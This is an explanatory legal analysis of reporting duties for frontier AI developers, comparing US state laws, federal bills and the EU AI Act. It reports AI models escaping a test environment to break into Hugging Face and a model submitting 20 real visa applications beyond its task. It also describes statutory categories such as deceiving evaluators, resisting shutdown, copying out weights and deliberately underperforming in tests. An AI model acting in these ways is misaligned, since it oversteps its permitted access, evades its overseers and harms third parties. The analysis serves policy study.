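# Statutory definitions of reportable frontier AI capabilities and the knowledge trigger for reporting duties

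## Reporting duties and the laws that impose them on AI developers

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* is a bill that Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. It would require developers of the most capable AI models to notify the Department of Commerce when a model shows certain dangerous abilities, or after certain incidents, such as theft of the model or an attempt by the model to escape human control. Most of the bill's reporting triggers resemble those in other AI laws. A more unusual one, section 2(b)(2)(D) (the "AI-research clause"), covers evidence that a model can speed up or automate the development of more advanced AI systems.

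It may be hard to determine when a company must tell the government that its model can speed up the making of stronger models, because the ability may grow a little with each version. The company may notice it first in how its own engineers work, and outsiders may not notice it at all.

The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Current federal arrangements are voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give agencies early access to their models, but it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or permits, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department,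 has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under such agreements, officials see what the companies have agreed to show them.

### Models, training compute and internal use

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process very large amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so reporting laws treat theft of the weights as a serious event. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The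 figure of 10^26 operations recurs in American bills. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about 116 days.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more compute than a legal threshold. CSIS traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and notes that the European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate models below it directly. Compute is only a proxy for capability, so a developer that finds a way to train with less compute may produce an equally capable model that stays below the threshold.

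Automated AI research and development means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce further AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments, checking results and finding faults. Much of it is internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before the public has access. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides stated in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest laboratories increasingly rely on their own systems to run experiments and write code, and that their most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. If that is right, a law that applies only from release will cover such models after their developers have already begun using them.

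Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. On that description, the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the breach that prompted it.

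### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give a public authority specified information when specified conditions are met. To work out what such a duty demands, a reader has to find in the text whom it covers, what they must report, what fact or state of mind activates the duty (the trigger), how long the developer then has to report (the reporting period), who receives the report, and what happens if the developer doesn't report.

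The AI Incident Reporting Act contains no compute figure for determining which models it covers. Instead, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the covered models and their developers. Nobody would have to report until the Secretary does so. In setting the thresholds, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities on the reportable list, so those capabilities help determine who must report as well as what they must report. The Secretary could not easily designate an unreleased model by name if nobody in government knew it existed. Regulations could avoid this problem by designating every model above a given threshold, which the text seems to allow.

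The FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Later substantial modifications count toward the total. Larger developers would have heavier duties. A "large" developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over the preceding 36 months. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents, the bill's term for listed events such as theft of weights or loss of control. Large developers would also report catastrophic risk arising from their models, and the summary expressly includes internal use. A company can tell from its own accounts whether these rules apply to it, but it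 cannot do so under Moran's bill until the regulations exist.

Reporting duties range from abilities that have not yet harmed anyone to thefts that have already happened. Moran's bill gives a developer seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, while New York's law allows 72 hours.

Reports under Moran's bill would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of some of them. Moran's office said Congress would hear of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, and gave evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself as an example. But the bill's text has no such category. Its 48-hour rule applies to reports that present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and a developer could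 discover that a model speeds up research without any such risk being apparent. The bill also requires notice within 30 days, but read literally, this applies only to supplemental reports, which developers file as they learn more. That limit may be a drafting error. The bill exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, so the public would not see them.

Other bills name different recipients for reports. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive them, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them too. The AI Kill Switch Act would send them to the Department of Homeland Security.

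A developer that failed to report under Moran's bill would risk a civil penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. Penalties under the FRONTIER Act can reach $1 million per violation per day. These penalties matter only if someone discovers the failure to report, so Moran's bill lets the Secretary subpoena witnesses and inspect company records.

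A developer that reports receives a good deal of protection. Nobody may use the report as evidence against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no federal, state or local government may use the contents to regulate it. However, agencies may act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, the Secretary may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself, and the developer stays liable for whatever others can prove from independent information. The bill gives Commerce no express power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time under a final order. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

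### The laws and bills in December 2026

| Instrument | Origin | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Sen. Scott Wiener | Law; the governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | New York legislature | Law; the governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois legislature | Approved by mid-2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Law; enacted in June 2024 |
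| AI Incident Reporting Act | Rep. Moran (R-Texas) | Bill; introduced 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R-California) and Trahan (D-Massachusetts) | Bill; in committee since 23 July 2026, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu (D-California) and Moran | Bill; in committee, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) | Reps. Whitesides (D-California) and Harrigan (R-North Carolina) | Bill; introduced August 2026 |

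The state laws are generally less demanding than the proposals that preceded them. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. New York legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act before it became law. According to CSIS, heavy proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have passed. Illinois is a partial exception because SB 315 requires third-party evaluation. As of December 2026, the RAISE Act's duties are still a few weeks from taking effect, based on the starting date in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

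In Europe, a Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act and details the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. It sets tiered deadlines for reporting incidents, based on their severity. European rules also cover more kinds of harm than the American ones, including violations of rights and damage to the environment.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered research funding, school curricula and workforce programs. Saxena (2026) explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they divided it because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce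 Committee.

The reporting provisions changed between the discussion draft and the July bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft required incident reports to go to CAISI and defined a large developer only by revenue of more than $500 million. The draft also protected employees who report violations of federal AI law from retaliation. The advocacy group ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill offers whistleblowers no avenue. The lack of one weakens the reporting duty, because an employee is often the only person who both knows of an unreported event and has a reason to disclose it.

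The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act comes closest to the subject of the AI-research clause, though it is hardly a reporting law. Its sponsors presented it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could request a company's internal figures, including its estimates of work completed without human review. As Whitesides's office describes it, this authority is part of the testing agreements between government and industry, so apparently only companies with an agreement would have to provide figures, and only when an evaluator asked.

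### Federal preemption and the end of the 119th Congress

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would therefore preempt, or displace, state reporting duties in those areas. Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to cover. A court could read "new" as sparing duties already in force, but the sponsors evidently intend otherwise. State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. Moran's bill has no preemption clause, so a developer could have to report the same event to both Commerce and a state.

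The June draft would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI development for three years. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state measures, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill would have required incident reports within 15 days. That bill had died in the state senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". At a panel in December, Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year clause in the frontier bill, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the draft's did, but it appears permanent, since the bill's published summary mentions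 no expiry date.

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Neither appears to have happened by the start of December. The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her summary of 19 November replaces the preemption clause with a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to Politico's reporting, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to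 the changes, and the full text was still unpublished at the end of November.

House Republicans still hope to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of 24 November. The provision it describes, $100 million a year for CAISI, matches the June draft and does not appear in the FRONTIER Act summary, so a bill passed on that schedule might contain no reporting duty. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the same weeks. Any bill that fails to pass before the old Congress ends lapses and must be reintroduced. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing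 of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. Moran now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with Whitesides and Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and the caucus plans to help write AI bills.

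## Capabilities, incidents and risks as things a law can make reportable

A law can require a developer to report a capability (what its model can do), an incident (what has happened) or a risk (what may happen). Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write the code to exploit them. That is a capability, even if nobody ever uses it. If an extortionist uses the model to shut down a hospital, that is an incident. The risk is the chance that somebody will do this, together with the harm it would cause. It depends on the capability, but also on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how well hospitals protect themselves.

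An incident has a date and usually leaves records, so an official can check afterwards whether the developer reported it on time. But a law that covers only incidents gives officials no warning before the first one. Developers find capabilities by testing, and a model may have a capability for months before anyone runs the test that reveals it. A risk is an estimate that competent people can disagree about, so it is hard to prove that a developer should have reported it.

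| Instrument | Capability | Incident | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No separate report | "Critical safety incident" | Periodic summaries of "catastrophic risk" from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | No separate report | "Critical safety incident", with a broader definition | Periodic summaries, as in the states |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has "high impact capabilities" | "Serious incident" | Assessments under the Code of Practice |
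| AI Incident Reporting Act | Subparagraphs (C), (D) and (E) | Subparagraphs (A), (B) and (F) | No separate report, but a condition in several subparagraphs |

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Its drafters borrowed heavily from the other two laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

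Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it from the California code, a "catastrophic risk" must be "foreseeable and material". It is a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

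- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed version (the text as one chamber passed it) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures and the same three routes to harm. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a model that carried out a thousand unconnected frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. The definition also excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

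All three state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control counts on the same condition. Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The last is a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Only the deception category can make a developer's discovery about its model reportable before anyone is harmed.

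The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but drops the injury conditions. Any unauthorized access to the weights counts, as does any "loss of control", which the definitions section leaves undefined. The bill also extends the weapons provision to cyber weapons and applies it to any assistance "not publicly available", whether or not it reaches expert level. Under the federal bill, the escape of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face breach would be a reportable loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Without an injury, the state definitions would probably have required OpenAI to report it only if the models had also deceived the company in the way the statutes describe.

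Large developers must report risk separately, by sending the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. The FRONTIER Act would require the same summaries to be sent to the Commerce Department. Because the summaries follow a schedule and are not triggered by events, a developer that discovers something alarming just after filing one may not have to report it until the next.

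These texts mainly treat capabilities as something for developers to measure. A large developer must publish a framework with the thresholds it has chosen for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and must summarize its assessment results when it deploys the model. Because "deploy" means making a model available to third parties, the developer need not publish a summary for a model it keeps inside the company.

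None of the definitions covers the acceleration of AI research as such. A model that writes training code and runs experiments with its developer's permission is not helping anyone build a weapon, committing a crime or evading control. A lawyer could argue for indirect coverage, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to the use of "a frontier model" and to an incident involving "a frontier model", but doesn't require them to be the same model. A developer's use of one model to build a second might then create a catastrophic risk, if the second could foreseeably escape control and kill more than 50 people. But few developers would volunteer that reading, and one that did would report the risk to the state only in a periodic summary. A developer may also write an AI-research threshold into its own framework. The statutes would then require it to follow the framework, but not to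 file an incident report when a model crossed the threshold. The reported November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which would require disclosure of recursive self-improvement, suggests that Trahan sees a gap here.

New York's legislature evidently hoped that incident reports would reveal capabilities anyway, since it found that timely reporting lets the government monitor the emergence of advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. The first version of the RAISE Act suited that purpose better because its definition of "safety incident" included any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie (2025) described it. The amended definition keeps a similar test only for deception, so the state will mostly learn of a new capability after it has injured someone.

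### California's "dangerous capability"

California's bill once had a separate definition of capability. The July 2025 version, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. The definition did not include AI research. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass harm "involving a dangerous capability" and set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50.

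By September the bill no longer defined the term separately. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists "collapsing" the definition into that of catastrophic risk among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes a smaller maximum penalty, the removal of independent audits and the limiting of some incident categories to cases of actual harm. The committee gave no more specific reason for collapsing the definition, but there may also have been a drafting reason. The July text used the term mainly as a component of catastrophic risk, so a drafter could move its contents there without deleting any separate duty to report a capability.

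The wording changed in the move, however. The July text referred to a model's "capacity" to do something, while the final law refers to a model "doing" it. The final law no longer covers assisting a human in a cyberattack, only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. For crimes, it replaced "limited human intervention" with no meaningful oversight. These changes narrowed the definition, though the drop from 100 people to 50 broadened it somewhat. The July committee amendments would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, whereas the enacted law requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. Under the July approach, a later legislature could have added AI research to the list of capabilities by inserting one line. Under the final text, it would have to fit AI research into a definition built around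 a single incident with mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which doesn't suit it well.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A legislature also has to decide which models the duty covers, and it can define them by training compute or by capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two. Outsiders can verify a compute figure fairly easily. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can stop tracking risk. Capability thresholds avoid much of that problem, but capabilities are harder to measure.

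The paper cites American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s as a warning. The controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that number, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Later the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An AI compute threshold could become outdated in the same way, as cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above it.

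Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both capability and compute to set reporting requirements. They applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", defined by "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. AI research wasn't among them, but the words "such as" allowed for other tasks. The definition also covered models that could easily be modified to perform at that level, and safeguards didn't exempt a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on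 20 January 2025, but the 10^26 figure and the examples of danger appear in later state laws and federal bills.

The version of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. This performance test guarded against leaving out efficient, capable models. The final version dropped it and excluded cheap models by covering a newly trained model only if it both exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 has neither a performance test nor a cost threshold, though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an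 entry in a database of AI laws. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a restriction that SB 53 lacks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. In adjusting the threshold, the Under Secretary must consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Hardware progress may be a reason to raise it, because 10^26 operations become cheap and common. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because the same capability then requires less compute, but only Congress could make that change.

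### The European route

In the European Union, a developer's first report is about whether its general-purpose model has "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties under the AI Act. Roughly, a model has this status if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The 10,000 chips that would take 116 days to reach the American threshold would reach the European one in about 12 days.

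Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The developer can therefore owe notice before training ends. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the seven criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, performance on benchmarks and the number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute above the European threshold is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, whereas under the American executive order's placeholder it was both.

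Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that has already led to harm, such as the death of even one person, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discovering that a model speeds up AI research is therefore not a serious incident if no harm has followed.

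The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that developers should consider when they identify systemic risks. A developer that follows the Code may therefore have to discuss this capability in the documents it gives the EU's AI Office. Officials would then learn about the capability through a risk assessment, but discovering it doesn't by itself start a reporting period.

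### Subparagraphs (A) to (G) of the AI Incident Reporting Act

The bill that Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives uses the term "reportable activity" for both capabilities and incidents. It lists seven kinds, three of which concern capabilities.

Subparagraph (A) of Moran's bill covers behaviour by which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorized access, even if the attempt fails and causes no harm. Developers may leave out behaviour seen in a test only if a test designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in deployment. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have a simpler exclusion for deception in tests designed to produce it, so a worrying test result could be reportable under Moran's bill but exempt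 under the others.

Under (B), a developer would report theft of the model's weights, unauthorized access to them, and any attempted theft that it judges had "a credible prospect" of success. The subparagraph also covers a model's own attempts to copy its weights out, but its closing words, "outside of a testing environment", are ambiguous. An attempt that begins inside a test is exempt if those words describe where the attempt takes place, but reportable if they describe where the weights would go. Regulations would need to settle this, because the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

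Subparagraph (C) is the first to address capabilities, and it covers those that could "materially enable or accelerate" cyber operations against important software or infrastructure. Subparagraph (E) uses the same verbs for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, where the model gives "uplift" to people who otherwise couldn't obtain such abilities. The state definitions don't include explosives. Under both (C) and (E), the capability must be of a scale, speed or sophistication that "could pose serious risks" to national security or public safety, so the developer has to judge a risk to know whether the capability is reportable. Subparagraph (D) covers evidence that a model has demonstrated an ability to accelerate or automate AI research, and it has its own condition about what the developer knows or believes.

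Near misses fall under (F). A developer must report if an incident or harm of the listed types was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. If a user obtains a poison recipe from a model but fails because a chemical supplier refuses the order, that is a near miss, because the developer had nothing to do with the outcome. If the model's own filter had blocked the recipe, there would be nothing to report under (F). The distinction makes sense, because a disaster prevented by luck exposes a weakness in the developer's safeguards. But the word "only" could let a developer avoid reporting. If its monitoring team had also flagged the user an hour before the supplier refused, the developer could claim that its safeguards had contributed and that no near miss had occurred.

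The near-miss rule also fits the capability subparagraphs poorly. It refers to "an incident or harm of a type described in" (A) to (E), yet (C), (D) and (E) describe abilities. For cyberattacks and weapons, a reader can infer the harm the ability would cause, but it is much less clear what would count as narrowly avoiding harm from faster AI research.

Finally, (G) lets the Secretary of Commerce add, by rulemaking, any other capability, incident or combination of circumstances relating to serious harm. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. It can therefore cover dangers much earlier than the state laws do, but it gives developers far less guidance about how severe a harm must be to count as "serious".

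### Whether a capability can "occur"

The reporting duty applies when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". This wording suits an event such as a theft but not a capability, which a model has from some point in training until somebody changes or deletes the model.

Suppose a developer finishes training a large model in March. In May its engineers see smaller models from the same family chaining software flaws into working attacks, and they infer that the large model can too. In June they test it and confirm this. If a capability occurs when the model acquires it, the activity occurred by March, and the May inference might be enough to require a report. If a capability occurs when the model first displays it, the activity does not occur until June, and a developer that never ran the test might never have to report. The wording of subparagraph (D),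 "has demonstrated the ability", favours the second reading for AI research, but (C) and (E) contain no such words.

A court would probably not conclude that capabilities can never occur. Judges generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect, and this one would nullify subparagraphs (C) and (E). The drafters also seem to have had discovery in mind, since each report must describe the "incident, behavior, or capability" and give the date on which the developer "discovered the relevant information". Even if (C) and (E) have some effect, it remains unclear whether a developer must report a capability it has inferred but not yet seen.

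If a developer releases six covered versions of a model in a year and the same capability persists in all of them, the reporting duty applies to each version, because it attaches to activity "related to a covered model". The Secretary must try to minimize duplication and could allow one report for a family of models. When the regulations take effect, developers of existing models may have known about the models' capabilities for months. The most natural reading is that the seven-day deadline would run from the day a model becomes a covered model, which would bring many reports in the first week. Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring a report when reportable activity has occurred or when a covered model has a listed capability.

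### Designating models by the capabilities they must report

The scheme looks circular because the Secretary must give weight to reportable capabilities when designating covered models. The Secretary therefore needs to know about dangerous capabilities to decide which models to cover, but only developers of covered models must report them.

The problem is not entirely circular, because the Secretary can learn about models in other ways. CAISI tests some of them under voluntary agreements, developers publish test results, and the bill requires consultation with developers and outside experts. This may be enough for cyber and weapons capabilities, since outsiders with access to a model can test for them. The ability to speed up AI research is harder for outsiders to detect, particularly in a model that only its developer uses. It is also unclear whether the bill's inspection powers would help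 before designation, since they apply to developers "subject to this section".

If the regulations covered every model able to accelerate AI research to a stated degree, a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied, and the result that brought the model under the law would also be the result it had to report. A developer that preferred not to know could skip the test. A compute threshold like the FRONTIER Act's removes this temptation, because the developer knows it is covered before it tests anything. Moran's bill seems to permit a compute threshold, since its text includes "capability or other thresholds".

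The Secretary's authority to write such rules looks fairly secure. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that an agency can still define a term when Congress has expressly told it to. Moran's bill gives the Secretary that instruction. The 180 days it allows may be too short, because making a federal rule with public notice and comment takes from several months to several years. A company that fine-tunes someone else's covered model can also become a covered developer if the Secretary finds that the change brings the model up to a threshold.

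The paper also describes a way to cover models whose capabilities nobody in government yet knows. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already made in the United States and treats any chemical not on it as new. A regulator could similarly cover each unfamiliar AI model until officials understood what it could do. That would include an unreleased model with unknown research ability, but the regulator would still need a practical test of unfamiliarity. According to the paper, that test would probably rest on either a proxy for unknown capabilities or the regulator's power to sort models by a set procedure.

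## Models that materially accelerate AI research and engineering

The AI-research clause of Moran's bill covers "evidence" that a covered model, "when unprompted", has shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" work on "advanced artificial intelligence systems". The clause lists five kinds of work: research, development, evaluation, engineering and improvement. The phrase about compressed timelines that follows is an example, not an extra condition, because it is introduced by "including". The clause ends with a condition about what the developer knows or believes about the danger.

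The bill defines "covered model" and "artificial intelligence" but none of the other terms in this clause. On the narrowest readings, the clause would cover almost nothing that AI models do today, but on the broadest, most developers of covered models would probably have to report as soon as the regulations took effect.

The clause does not require that anyone outside the company have access to the model. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, therefore reads it as covering models that a developer uses only internally. The report quotes the words "when unprompted" but does not discuss how far they limit the duty.

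### Evidence of a demonstrated ability

The AI-research clause makes evidence of a capability reportable, whereas subparagraphs (C) and (E), on cyberattacks and weapons, make the capabilities themselves reportable. In American courts, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable. By that standard, an engineer's remark that a project took half the usual time would be evidence. On a narrower reading, only something like a controlled test with results that would persuade a sceptic would count. The choice of reading matters most when results conflict. If a model passes one test of research ability and fails nine, its developer has evidence of the ability on the broad reading, even though the developer might fairly conclude that the model lacks that ability.

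The words "has demonstrated the ability" limit the clause to something the model has shown, so a forecast would not be enough. A strict reading requires the model to have sped up a real project, while a looser one requires only success at representative test tasks. The word "ability" favours the looser reading, since a learner demonstrates the ability to drive by passing a driving test, before driving anywhere alone. But test tasks tend to be self-contained and easy to score, while real research often isn't, so a model could do well on them and still save its developer little time. Tests can also miss real ability, since a model that deliberately performs badly in them has demonstrated nothing under this clause. A developer that noticed might have to report the deception under subparagraph (A).

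### "When unprompted"

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives to a language model, which produces nothing until it receives one. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run code or use websites and returns the results to it as new input, so one instruction can lead to hundreds of steps. Developers usually also give an agent standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any task.

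"Unprompted" could therefore mean any of the following:

- the model received no input at all;
- the model received input, but nobody asked it to do AI research;
- somebody may have asked for the research, but nobody directed the model step by step;
- the model did the research in ordinary use, and not in a test designed to elicit it.

The first meaning is the most literal, but a court would look for another because the first would leave the clause covering almost nothing. Even an agent that starts work at two o'clock every night does so because a timer sends it a message.

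In ordinary English, "unprompted" suggests that nobody requested the AI research. An employee who spends a month alone on a project her manager assigned has worked independently, but not unprompted. On this reading, the clause covers a model that takes up AI research without being asked. It excludes research done on instruction, which is how most such work is done. A model could double the pace of a laboratory's research, and the developer would owe no report under this clause as long as its engineers had asked for the work.

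A drafter could reasonably want to cover only models that start building AI systems without being asked, which is a rarer and stranger event than helping on request. Every good coding model helps the people who build AI, and a law that covered all such help might bring the Commerce Department many reports with little useful information. But this limit fits poorly with the clause's own example of a danger, compressed timelines, because more capable systems arrive just as early when the model is following instructions.

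The initiative reading is also hard to apply to unrequested steps within a requested task. Anthropic disclosed an example in October 2026, though it did not involve AI research. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August. A person had prompted the run but not the filing. Similarly, if a model asked to repair a training program went on to design a better training method, a lawyer could as easily call the work prompted as unprompted.

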